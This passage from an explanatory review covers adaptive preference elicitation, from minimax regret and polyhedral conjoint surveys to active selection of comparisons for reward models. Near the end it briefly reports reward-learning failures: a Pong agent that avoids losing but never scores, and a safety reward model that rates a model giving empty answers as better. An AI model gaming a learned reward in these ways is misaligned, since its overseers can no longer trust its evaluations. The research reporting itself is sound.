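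The result is exact if users make no errors. Under the logit rule, asking about the best pair to recommend may be worse than asking the best question, by at most about 0.28/β. If β is 0.05 per euro, the difference is at most about €5.60.

Value of information better suits an assistant that is about to book one trip, while expected information gain better suits one that will use what it learns for many later decisions it can't foresee.

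### Guarding against the worst case

All of these scores need a prior, and an assistant that faces a new kind of decision may not have the data to build one. A good average result may also not be enough when a mistake would be serious. Minimax regret needs only a set of preferences that the user could have, without probabilities. The regret of an option is how much utility the user loses by getting it instead of their favourite. For each option, the method finds the largest regret that any of the possible preferences could produce, and it recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest.

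Viappiani and Boutilier use an example with five options that differ in two features. A user's utility is $w$ times the first feature plus $(1 - w)$ times the second, and $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The table also shows each option's expected utility if all values of $w$ are equally likely.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | Expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
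| A | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Minimax regret selects E because E is never more than 0.5 worse than the best option, even though it isn't the best for any value of $w$. Maximising expected utility selects B instead.

To choose a question, the method considers the least helpful answer it could get. Asking the user to compare A with D reduces the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.07 at most, whichever they prefer. Checking every pair takes time when there are many options, so a common shortcut is to compare the current recommendation with the option that could make the user regret it most. Here that means comparing E with D, which reduces the largest regret to 0.1. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*,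 compared several such procedures for standard gambles. (The polyhedral method from adaptive surveys also manages without a prior, but it tries to narrow down the partworths as fast as possible, whatever the decision.)

The main weakness of minimax regret is response error, which can distort the results of its basic form as badly as those of plain halving. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by allowing a limited total amount of error across the answers.

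The Los Angeles housing system motivated the method. On any given night, the city had more than 66,000 people experiencing homelessness, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials can say which of two allocation policies they prefer, but they find it very hard to say how much fairness they would give up for efficiency. A worst-case guarantee is attractive here because a bad policy would affect thousands of people. The choice of guarantee also matters, because in simulations the best questions for keeping regret low differed from the best questions for keeping the user's utility above a minimum.

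### Looking only one question ahead

Most of these methods score a question as if it were the last one, to save computing time. With 100 yes-or-no questions to choose from, a system that looks one question ahead has to consider 200 combinations of question and answer. Looking three questions ahead raises this to 8 million.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows how this shortcut can go wrong. His abstract example can be restated using six towns around a lake. The user would love two neighbouring towns, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and dislike the other four, at about 0.05, but the assistant doesn't know which two the user would love. It can book one of six mystery tours, each equally likely to end in either of two neighbouring towns, or a hotel elsewhere, which the user would rate at about 0.75.

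Suppose the assistant asks about one town and the user loves it. The user's other favourite could be on either side, so the best tour has an expected utility of about 0.73, still slightly below the hotel. If the user dislikes the town, the tours have an even lower expected utility. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and the assistant books the hotel without asking anything. But at most three correctly answered questions would identify both towns and raise the utility to 0.95. Boutilier deducts only 0.02 per question, so asking would clearly be better.

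Expected information gain doesn't have this problem, because it gives a question about a single town a score of 0.92 bits. However, it would give the question the same score if the user preferred the hotel to all six towns.

Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole conversation as one planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If $P$ is the system's current probability distribution and $P_y$ the distribution after answer $y$, the value of being at $P$ is

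$$V(P) = \max\Big\{ \max_a EU(a),\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \sum_y P(y)\, V(P_y)\Big] \Big\}$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of question $q$. (The full version also discounts later steps.) The system acts when the first term is larger and asks when the second is. Since $V$ appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of the questions that could follow it.

Solving this exactly is rarely possible. For a problem with just four outcomes, Boutilier's approximation took over three hours to compute in advance. After that, the program could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It usually asked few questions, but sometimes it got stuck in a loop or asked for information it already had. Those timings come from a 2002 computer, but faster hardware would help only to a limited extent. Vayanos and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is NP-hard, so the computing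 time probably grows exponentially in the worst case. They compromise by planning a batch of questions and revising the plan as the answers come in.

It is unclear how often looking only one step ahead does serious damage. Chajewska and colleagues used this approach, and the average loss after their last question was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system can also detect the problem by checking the expected loss from acting immediately. In the lake example, booking the hotel straight away has an expected loss of 0.2, so there is still something to learn even though no single question scores above zero. The system could then choose questions by expected information gain until one scores above zero.

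### When the model of the person is wrong

Every score depends on the system's assumptions about the user. Suppose the travel assistant assumes that 5% of answers to the coach question are wrong, but the real figure is 20%. When a user picks the coach, the assistant assigns a 95% probability, instead of 80%, to the user wanting either a cheap trip or few changes. It then scores the flying question at 0.17 bits instead of 0.47. Its overconfidence therefore makes it less likely to ask the question that could correct the error.

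The problem is worse if the user fits none of the profiles. If someone mainly wants to arrive before dark, the assistant will still attribute their answers to one of its four profiles. Its entropy will fall as usual, and it may end up nearly certain of something false. More questions may not help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

Something similar may have happened when Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with other systems, including a standard adaptive test, which assumes that people differ along a single scale. The test met its stopping criterion after 6.7 questions on average, but by then it had achieved only 31% of the possible improvement, and further questions hardly helped. A single scale is probably too simple for opinions on everything from religion to science. The criterion measured how precisely the test had placed someone on its scale, which is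 little evidence that the scale was the right one.

A broad prior is safer than a narrow one. In the prenatal study, the algorithm usually overestimated how much a woman would lose if it stopped asking questions, so it tended to ask too many rather than too few. Language models tend to err in the other direction when they supply the prior. Choudhury and colleagues found that these models put far too much probability on a few possibilities. Their method therefore has the model list diverse candidates and treats them all as equally likely.

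## What happened when adaptive surveys were tried?

Market researchers were adapting questions to individual respondents long before AI assistants existed. In the 1980s, Richard Johnson, the founder of Sawtooth Software, developed Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a program that interviewed people on a personal computer. ACA was the dominant adaptive method until the early 2000s, according to *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* (Dahan, Hauser and colleagues, 2002).

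An ACA interview about hotels would go roughly like this:

1. The respondent rates the levels of each feature, such as a view of the sea, a garden or a car park. (They can skip features like price, where everyone prefers the same end of the scale.)
2. For each feature, they rate how much the difference between the best and worst levels matters to them. This gives the program a first, rough estimate of the partworths.
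3. They compare pairs of hotels that differ in two or three features, and indicate on a nine-point scale which one they prefer and how strongly. After each answer, the program updates the partworths and chooses the next pair.
4. They estimate how likely they would be to book each of a few complete hotels, which helps to put the partworths on a realistic scale.

In the paired comparisons, the program looks for two hotels that it predicts the respondent will like about equally. The rationale is that if it already predicts a strong preference for a sea view over a free breakfast, asking about them would add little information.

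That reasoning works well for simple choices, but less well for ratings. If a rating is off by about one point on average, whatever the pair, it measures a strong preference between two hotels as precisely as a weak one. Pairs that always come out even also reveal little about how much the features matter in absolute terms. Someone who is indifferent between a sea view and a free breakfast may value each at €5 or each at €50. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argued that balanced pairs tend to be inefficient for ratings. In one real data set, they also found that balanced pairs led to response errors at least as large as a fixed questionnaire did.

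### Cutting the region of possible partworths

Toubia, Hauser and Simester's *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004) proposed a method for surveys in which people choose the option they like best. The program tracks all the partworths that fit the respondent's answers so far. These form a region with flat sides (a polyhedron), and each answer cuts a piece off it.

Suppose an hour saved is worth between €0 and €40 to a user, and avoiding a change of trains is worth between €0 and €20. On a chart with the value of an hour along the bottom and the value of avoiding a change up the side, the region is a rectangle 40 wide and 20 high. The program then repeats four steps:

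1. It finds the centre of the region and the longest axis. The centre of the rectangle is at €20 for an hour and €10 for a change, and the longest axis runs horizontally through it.
2. It finds the two points where this axis meets the edge. One represents a user who places no value on time, and the other a user who values an hour at €40. Both would pay €10 to avoid a change.
3. For each of these imaginary users, it finds the trip they would like best within a fixed budget. The budget charges for each feature what a user at the centre would pay for it.
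4. It shows the real user these trips, and keeps the part of the region that fits their choice.

The budget in the third step makes the cut pass close to the centre. The imaginary user who values time spends the budget on speed, while the other spends it on something else. Since both trips use nearly the whole budget, a user at the centre would find them about equally good.

In this example, the program might offer a 3-hour trip for €160 and an 8-hour trip for €60, both without changes. A user who picks the fast trip values an hour at more than €20, so the remaining possible values form a 20-by-20 square. A question about changes could also have removed half the rectangle, but would have left the value of an hour as uncertain as before. The program can next ask whether avoiding a change is worth €10, and then return to the value of an hour. Trips that differ in both duration and changes would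 cut the region diagonally.

With a dozen or more partworths, finding the longest line through the region would take too long with a respondent waiting. The program instead finds the region's centre, defined as the point with the largest geometric mean distance from the sides. It fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around that point and uses the ellipsoid's longest axis. If each question offers four options, the program uses the two longest axes, which have four ends. Each answer then provides three comparisons, because the respondent prefers the chosen option to each of the others.

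A question that cuts through the centre isn't usually hard to answer. Before the first answer, the program gives the two trips equal odds of being picked. But only users who value an hour at close to €20 would find the choice difficult, and most values in the rectangle are far from that.

### Sixteen questions for simulated respondents

Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents, whose true partworths they knew. Each respondent answered 16 questions, and each question offered four products. The products had four features, each with four levels.

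The researchers varied how accurately people answered and how much they differed from one another, and simulated 1,000 respondents for each combination. If two products were identical except that one had the best level of a feature and the other had the worst, a "noisy" (less accurate) respondent with average partworths would pick the worse product 27% of the time, compared with about 0.25% for an accurate one.

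The polyhedral questions competed against three alternatives. One was a fixed questionnaire that showed the levels in balanced combinations, and another chose questions at random. The third was a fixed questionnaire that the researchers had improved using the average partworths from an earlier simulated survey. The table shows the typical error in the estimated partworths, where 1 is the average size of a true partworth:

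| Simulated respondents | Fixed | Random | Fixed, improved by earlier survey | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, very different | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Accurate, similar | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Noisy, very different | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Noisy, similar | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The polyhedral method had the smallest error when answers were accurate. When answers were noisy and people were similar, the fixed questionnaire had the smallest error. When answers were noisy and people were very different, adapting the questions didn't help either, at least with the estimation method used for these figures.

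Random questions did surprisingly well, given how badly they do in theory. With accurate respondents, the polyhedral method's error was only 4–6% smaller than that of random questions. When respondents were both accurate and similar to one another, it predicted their favorite product 76% of the time, against 75% for random questions. Even in that group, it gave the most accurate estimates for only 47% of respondents, though this was more than for any other questionnaire.

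This is partly because these estimates use hierarchical Bayes, which combines a person's answers with those of all the other respondents. Random questions differ from person to person, so the group as a whole answers a wide variety of questions. The fixed questionnaire asked everyone the same 16 questions, and its balanced design is ideal only if all partworths are zero.

An assistant facing a cold start may have no other users to learn from. Toubia and colleagues also estimated each person's partworths from that person's answers alone, using the centre of the remaining region. In both accurate groups, the polyhedral method's error was then about a third smaller than with random questions (0.54 against 0.81, and 0.57 against 0.86). This comparison somewhat favours the polyhedral method, because its questions keep the region compact and the centre of a compact region is a good estimate. But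 it suggests that adaptive questioning helps more when a system has data from only one person.

A weighted average of the person's own estimate and the population average had the smallest error for all four kinds of respondent, from 0.40 for the accurate, similar ones to 0.87 for the noisy, similar ones. The researchers used the true population average, which a real survey would have to estimate.

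Estimates were about 25% more accurate after 16 questions than after 8, and a further 12% more accurate after 24. If these figures refer to the size of the error, an error of 100 after 8 questions would fall to 75 after 16 and 66 after 24. Diminishing returns are normal with noisy answers, because statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. At that rate, doubling the questions would reduce the error by about 29%, and going from 16 to 24 would reduce it by about 18%. The simulated respondents never got tired, but Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that with real people, extra questions can make predictions of real behaviour worse.

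### Surveys about real products

A business school used the polyhedral method to redesign its 12-month programmes for executives. Toubia and colleagues asked 354 potential students 12 questions each, and each question had them choose among four programmes. The programmes varied in eight features, including format, tuition and the age of classmates. Only about 16% of the people they invited took part, but 95% of those who started the choice questions finished them. The school later added a flexible format.

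Judging by their estimated partworths, these respondents fell between the accurate and noisy simulated ones, on average somewhat closer to the noisy ones. The school needed a single questionnaire for everyone, so the researchers couldn't compare the polyhedral questions with other questions.

The answers also can't show how accurate the estimates were. The final estimates fit all 12 choices of every respondent, but they would have done so however careless the respondents were, because the method only asks questions to which every answer is compatible with the earlier ones. Predicting later answers isn't a good test either. After any number of questions, the estimates predicted the remaining choices about 25% of the time, the same as guessing among four options. This is a sign that the method was working, since a question with a predictable answer would have added little information. A fair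 test of an adaptive survey needs separate questions or, better, real decisions.

An earlier experiment used real decisions. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 330 people to different online questionnaires about laptop bags. Afterwards, each participant received $100, could buy one of five bags that were new to the market, and kept the change.

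Dahan and colleagues reported that the polyhedral questions were consistently more accurate than both ACA and a fixed questionnaire at predicting people's answers to separate survey questions and which bag they took. Combinations of the methods did even better, but the researchers put these together after seeing the data, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are.

The manufacturer later launched the bags, partly because of this study, and sales of the features matched the predictions. This supports conjoint analysis in general more than any particular way of choosing questions. The purchases in the study are better evidence for the polyhedral method, although each person made only one and may have spent the researchers' $100 more freely than their own money.

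The experiment used an older version of the method, in which people rated how strongly they preferred one bag to another. If a respondent indicates that a handle is worth exactly €7 more than a pocket, that rules out every other value for the difference. A simple choice would show only that the handle is worth more, so ratings shrink the region of possible partworths faster. But ratings are never exact, so after enough questions no partworths fit all the answers, and the program has to choose its questions in another way.

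In simulations of this older version, the polyhedral questions were best or tied for best in every condition when there were few questions, but fixed questionnaires did better in some conditions when there were many. A good fixed questionnaire eventually covers all the features, so adapting the questions matters most when only a few can be asked.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Like plain halving, the 2004 method can permanently rule out the user's true partworths after one wrong answer. Later answers can then only push the estimate towards the edge of the remaining region.

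*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) dealt with this by reinterpreting the region as a probability distribution. The original method treats all points inside the region as equally likely and all points outside as impossible. It therefore has a prior, in which every combination of partworths is equally likely at the start. Once the method is described in terms of a prior and probabilities for the answers, researchers can change both.

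Their new version assumes that the respondent picks the best option with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If there are two options and the respondent picks the best one 90% of the time, this is the same as assuming that 80% of answers reflect the person's preferences and the other 20% are coin tosses, half of which are right. After one answer, the program gives 80% of the weight to the part of the region that fits the answer and 20% to the whole region. The part that doesn't fit keeps a probability of 10%, which later answers can raise again.

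After two answers, there are four possibilities: both answers count (64%), only the first counts (16%), only the second counts (16%), or neither does (4%). Each possibility has its own region, and the program averages the regions' centres and longest axes, weighted by these percentages. The number of possibilities doubles with each question, reaching 65,536 after 16 questions, so this version needs much more computation.

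The method also needs an error rate. The researchers estimated it from a pretest, but predictions were similar over a wide range of assumed rates. The method simplifies by using one rate for all questions, so the simulations tested it on answers generated with the logit rule.

Allowing for errors in people's answers improved the polyhedral questions in the conditions where they had done badly before, and so did using a more informative prior. In a field experiment, over 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand each completed two conjoint surveys, so the researchers could compare ways of choosing questions on the same person. This removes much of the random variation between groups. Toubia and colleagues concluded that the new methods "show promise".

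Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, found a simpler way to allow for errors. Their program represents uncertainty about the user's values with a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and updates it approximately after each answer. The most likely values form an ellipsoid, so the program doesn't have to track thousands of regions. Each answer shifts and squeezes the ellipsoid without completely ruling out any values.

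This also shows when the rules of the 2004 method make sense. For a choice between two options, the program needs only the expected difference in utility and its uncertainty. In a good question, the expected difference is small, as when the cut goes through the centre, and the uncertainty is large, as when the cut crosses the longest axis. These goals can conflict, and the normal distribution gives a way to weigh them against each other. In Sauré and Vielma's simulations, the method kept its advantage when respondents made many errors.

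### Twenty questions about risk

Economists have used adaptive questions to measure how people feel about risk. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called DOSE (dynamically optimized sequential experimentation). Each question is a simple choice, such as one between a gamble and a sure amount of money. The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain and stops after a set number of questions or once its estimates are precise enough.

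DOSE can estimate several things about a person at once, including loss aversion. Someone with a loss aversion of 2 feels a loss of €10 as strongly as a gain of €20. People with a value below 1 are called "loss tolerant" because they feel losses less strongly than gains. DOSE also estimates how consistently each person chooses, so it gives less weight to each answer from people who make many mistakes.

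To see how many questions DOSE needs, the researchers used the records of 120 people, mostly students, who had each answered 140 such questions in a laboratory. The program could look up only 20 of each person's answers, choosing them one at a time. These 20 contained most of the information in all 140.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 people based on these records and compared DOSE with two standard methods. One was the price list, a table of choices in which one option improves with each row and the person marks where they would switch. In the other, the person picks one lottery from a menu. DOSE's estimates were at least twice as close to the true values. These simulations probably make DOSE look a little better than it is, because real people don't follow a utility formula as closely as simulated ones.

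But DOSE also did well in a survey of 2,000 people representative of the US population, whose choices affected what they were paid. They took the survey twice, six months apart. A later paper, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (2024), reports that DOSE estimated people's attitudes to risk and to waiting for money more accurately than standard methods did, and that its estimates were more stable over time.

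Chapman and colleagues found that estimates from price lists changed more over the six months for people who chose inconsistently than for people who chose consistently, while DOSE's estimates were equally stable for both groups. This suggests that some of the apparent change in people's preferences was measurement error. Stability doesn't prove accuracy, though, since someone who misunderstands a question the same way twice will also look stable.

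Everyone also completed DOSE faster than price lists. People of all levels of cognitive ability completed DOSE equally quickly, but those with lower scores took especially long on price lists. Complicated questions can even exclude people altogether. Two earlier studies of loss aversion in representative samples lost more than 70% of their participants to nonresponse or inconsistent answers.

The US survey's main finding was that 53% of people were loss tolerant, which contradicted a well-known result of behavioural economics. Earlier laboratory studies had found only 13–30%. The difference seems to come mainly from who took part, rather than from the new method. DOSE had given conventional results in earlier studies, where 10% of the 439 participants, mostly students, were loss tolerant. In the US survey, 23% of the 101 participants who were under 35 and had a college education were loss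 tolerant. A system that takes its prior from students could therefore be wrong about other people, because the prior has a large influence on the result when the system can ask only a few questions.

### Does adapting the questions bias the estimates?

An adaptive program's early mistakes influence which questions it asks later, and Hauser and Toubia argued in a 2005 paper that this can bias the results. They found that when a program like ACA looks for balanced pairs, the partworths of minor features come out too large compared with those of major features. A company might then spend money on improvements that customers hardly care about. In their data, the bias was noticeable but not disastrous, about as large as ordinary response error.

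Choosing questions based on earlier answers can cause bias. As a simplified example, suppose avoiding a change of trains is worth €10 to a user, and each answer is equally likely to be €4 too high or €4 too low. A program asks once, and asks again only if the first answer seems low. Half the time, the first answer is €14 and the program accepts it. The other half, it is €6, and averaging it with a second answer gives either €10 or €6. The program's estimate is €11 on average, although the answers average €10, because the program corrects some of the low answers and none of the high ones.

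Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that this is not a problem for someone who uses Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ stand for the person's preferences, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for their answers, and $q_2$ for the second question, which the program chooses after seeing $y_1$. The probability of the whole interview is

$$P(y_1, q_2, y_2 \mid \theta) = P(y_1 \mid \theta)\; P(q_2 \mid y_1)\; P(y_2 \mid q_2, \theta)$$

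The middle term is the program's rule for choosing questions. It depends on the first answer but not directly on the person's preferences, so it is the same for every possible $\theta$ and cancels out when Bayes' rule compares them. The analyst therefore gets the same posterior as if the second question had been planned from the start.

Both arguments are correct, but they average over different things. Suppose half of all users value avoiding a change at €10 and the other half at €18, with the same errors of €4. An answer of €14 is equally likely to come from either group, so a Bayesian estimate is also €14. This is right on average for the users who gave that answer, but too high for those in the €10 group. Across all the answers the €10 group gives, the estimates will also be too high on average. Hauser and Toubia looked at how estimates turn out for a person with given preferences, while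 Liu and colleagues looked at what to conclude from given answers. An assistant is in the second situation because it sees users' answers but not their preferences.

Even so, the Bayesian argument only works if the prior and the error rate are right and the analysis includes everything that influenced the choice of questions. In ACA, the first ratings determine which pairs the program shows. If an analyst later discards these ratings and fits partworths to the pairs alone, the middle term no longer cancels, because the choice of pairs depends on information about the person that is missing from the analysis. The same would happen if an assistant used past bookings to choose its questions but ignored the bookings when estimating the user's preferences.

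## Do well-chosen comparisons help train robots and reward models?

A survey about hotels starts from a list of features and only has to measure how much each one matters. Someone who wants a robot to do a backflip, or a chatbot to give good advice, usually can't write such a list, but they can look at two attempts and say which is better. Researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an AI's behaviour, and then train the AI to get high scores.

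Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works with neural networks. Their system runs three processes side by side:

1. The AI acts in a game or a simulation and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the AI, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
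3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the answers so far.

The third process uses the logit rule, with the total reward of a clip as its utility. If the reward model gives the first clip 2 points and the second 1 point, it predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time (with β = 1). The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. In this example, it is 0.3 if the person picks the first clip and 1.3 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty small.

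Question selection enters in the second process. Even 1,000 clips form 499,500 pairs, and people can judge only a small fraction of them.

### Removing candidate rewards

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied adaptive questioning to a simulated car. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, so the program only had to learn the weights. The program created its own questions by computing pairs of drives that the car could physically make.

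The program chose questions by volume removal. After each answer, it updates the probability of every possible set of weights with Bayes' rule. Just before the rescaling step, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the volume removed. On average, a question removes

$$1 - \sum_y P(y)^2$$

where $P(y)$ is the predicted probability of answer $y$. In simulations, this found the right reward faster than questions that weren't chosen adaptively, and faster than picking from ready-made drives.

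The researchers then asked real users 10 questions each. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) reports that users preferred drives based on their learned weights to drives based on altered weights. However, most users had very similar learned weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator.

### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal can give its highest score to a useless question. With two options, the formula above can't exceed one half, and it reaches one half whenever both answers are equally likely, as they always are when the options are identical. Every candidate reward then loses half its probability and rescaling restores it, so the robot learns nothing. For two options, volume removal ranks questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does, because both depend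 only on how evenly the predicted answers split.

The method had worked in practice because its search for the best question was imperfect and tended to stop at questions that scored slightly lower but were more useful.

Nearly identical options also cause trouble. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's ideal. Volume removal may produce a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which few people could tell apart. A choice between 2 and 8 also divides the range at 5 but is far easier to answer. Expected information gain favours the easier question because it subtracts the uncertainty about the user's answer that would remain even with full knowledge of their preferences.

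Bıyık and colleagues compared information-gain and volume-removal questions in tests with people. Fifteen people worked with simulations of driving and of tossing objects, and 12 worked with a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from their answers to those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions, so part of its advantage came from volume removal's poor performance.

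### Asking where reward models disagree

Computing information gain requires a probability distribution over possible rewards, which is manageable for a few weights but hard for a neural network. As a rough substitute, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those for which the three models' predictions differed most.

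On some tasks, choosing pairs by using three networks to judge what the system didn't know did worse than choosing them at random. The researchers called the method crude, and three networks do seem a thin basis for that judgment. The timing of the questions had clearer effects. When the system asked everything at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an AI that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies never ended.

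With 700 human answers per task, simulated robots still did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. Training on Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed.

Later work on robots was more favourable to choosing pairs by disagreement. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in every experiment because it had reliably led to better behaviour than other ways of choosing pairs. There are also better substitutes now. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a way to compute information gain for neural networks. Tracking how the uncertainties of a million parameters are related would take a table of a trillion numbers. The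 method assumes that the variation that matters lies along a small number of directions, so with 100 directions the table has 10,000 entries. On simulated control tasks, it learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as four common alternatives and ran much faster.

### Do language models need fewer labels?

Reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. Two studies from 2026 tested whether choosing these comparisons carefully reduces the number of labels needed, and reached quite different conclusions.

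In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection method picked two answers and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100.

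| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Fine-tuned chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| One large and one small model, no judge | 10.0 | 13.7 |

For the chatbot, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen for a large gap in quality gave better results than 60,000 random ones. But the last row of the table casts doubt on whether choosing pairs this way reduced the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences. The method in that row produced the best chatbot without asking any questions. It always pairs answers from the same large and small model and assumes that the large model's answer is better. Fine-tuning seems to benefit from a strong contrast between good and bad answers, even when the label adds nothing new about anyone's preferences.

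The reward model is the better test, and there active selection reduced the data needed by only about a third. About 40,000 selected pairs matched the full data set built without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain outcome was not clearly better than choosing at random, because the results differed by less than 2 points, which the researchers treated as noise. When the prompts came from Skywork, a carefully curated data set for training reward models, its original pairs produced a better reward model than the actively selected ones.

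Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from selecting comparisons, even for fine-tuning. They used DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters, collecting new comparisons during training. Their selection method first picked the prompts for which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. With GPT-5 as the judge, a model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one trained on selected pairs. In some runs on one small model, general ability collapsed with random pairs but not with selected ones, while in others the selected pairs led to a collapse.

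Both studies favoured large gaps in quality, so the different results probably have more to do with the answers available. Melikidze and colleagues could combine answers from 30 models of very different ability. Oh and colleagues had only answers from the model they were training, which are likely to be more alike.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label because they are the most ambiguous. That depends on why a pair is ambiguous. Suppose the system knows how far apart two answers are but not which is better. If the gap is 0.2 on the reward scale, a person picks the better answer 55% of the time, and their choice provides 0.007 bits of information. If the gap is 3, they pick it 95% of the time, and their choice provides about 0.72 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. So a pair that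 looks like a tie on average can still be well worth labeling if one answer may turn out to be much better, but labeling a pair that the system already knows is a tie provides no information.

Neither of the two experiments used human labels, so they don't directly show how much human effort well-chosen comparisons would save. AI judges can also be badly wrong. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a 2-billion-parameter model gradually stopped answering, until all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge, a reward model trained for safety, still scored it higher than the starting version more than 70% of the time.

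### Why the savings shrink at scale

Large projects collect labels in batches, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next question would take too long. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of questions and the time needed to generate each one. Within a batch, the system can't use the answer to one question to choose another. If it is unsure whether people like long answers, the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs may all test length, although the first few dozen labels would have been enough to find out. Choosing pairs at random avoids this repetition without extra work. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), a method for robots, fills each batch with randomly drawn pairs but skips those on which its ensemble mostly agrees, since labeling them would add little information.

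Annotators also disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of them strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. A single reward model can only represent this as a slight shared preference for short answers. It will therefore treat a pair that differs in length as a near-tie, and a rule that selects pairs with unpredictable answers will keep choosing pairs like it. More labels will confirm the 60–40 split without resolving it. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason human answers were often less useful than simulated ones on the Atari games. An experiment with a single AI judge doesn't have this problem, so it may overstate how much selecting comparisons would help with many annotators.

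Selecting comparisons also adds computing costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an AI on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels, at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 out of $61, before the cost of selection. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, selection increased the time for each round of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. Selection could still save money when labels are expensive, for example if doctors have to compare medical advice.

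### A reward for everyone or for one person

A company that trains one reward model for all its users can use the same 60,000 comparisons for millions of people, but an assistant learning one user's preferences would have to get them all from that user. Even with a third fewer comparisons, answering the remaining 40,000 would take the user 33 to 56 hours at the 3 to 5 seconds per question that Christiano's contractors needed. Comparing two chatbot answers would take longer than that, because reading them is slower than watching the two short clips the contractors compared.

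The robot studies needed only 10 or 15 questions per person because they had only a few weights to learn. It is less clear how specific the results were to each person. Sadigh compared each user's learned weights with altered versions of those weights, and Bıyık and colleagues compared the results of two ways of questioning the same person. Neither study tested whether people preferred a robot trained on their own answers to one trained on somebody else's. Since most of Sadigh's users ended up with similar weights, the average user's weights might have worked about as well for them without asking them any questions.

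Chatbot answers differ from one another in far more ways than simulated drives do, so a personal reward model also needs a way to reduce how much it has to learn, such as combining components already learned from other people.

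## Can a language model choose informative questions?

The survey methods described so far need a list of features, but nobody has written one for a user who wants help with a wedding speech or a sore knee. A language model can make up for the missing list by suggesting what the user may want, writing questions about it and predicting how different people would answer.

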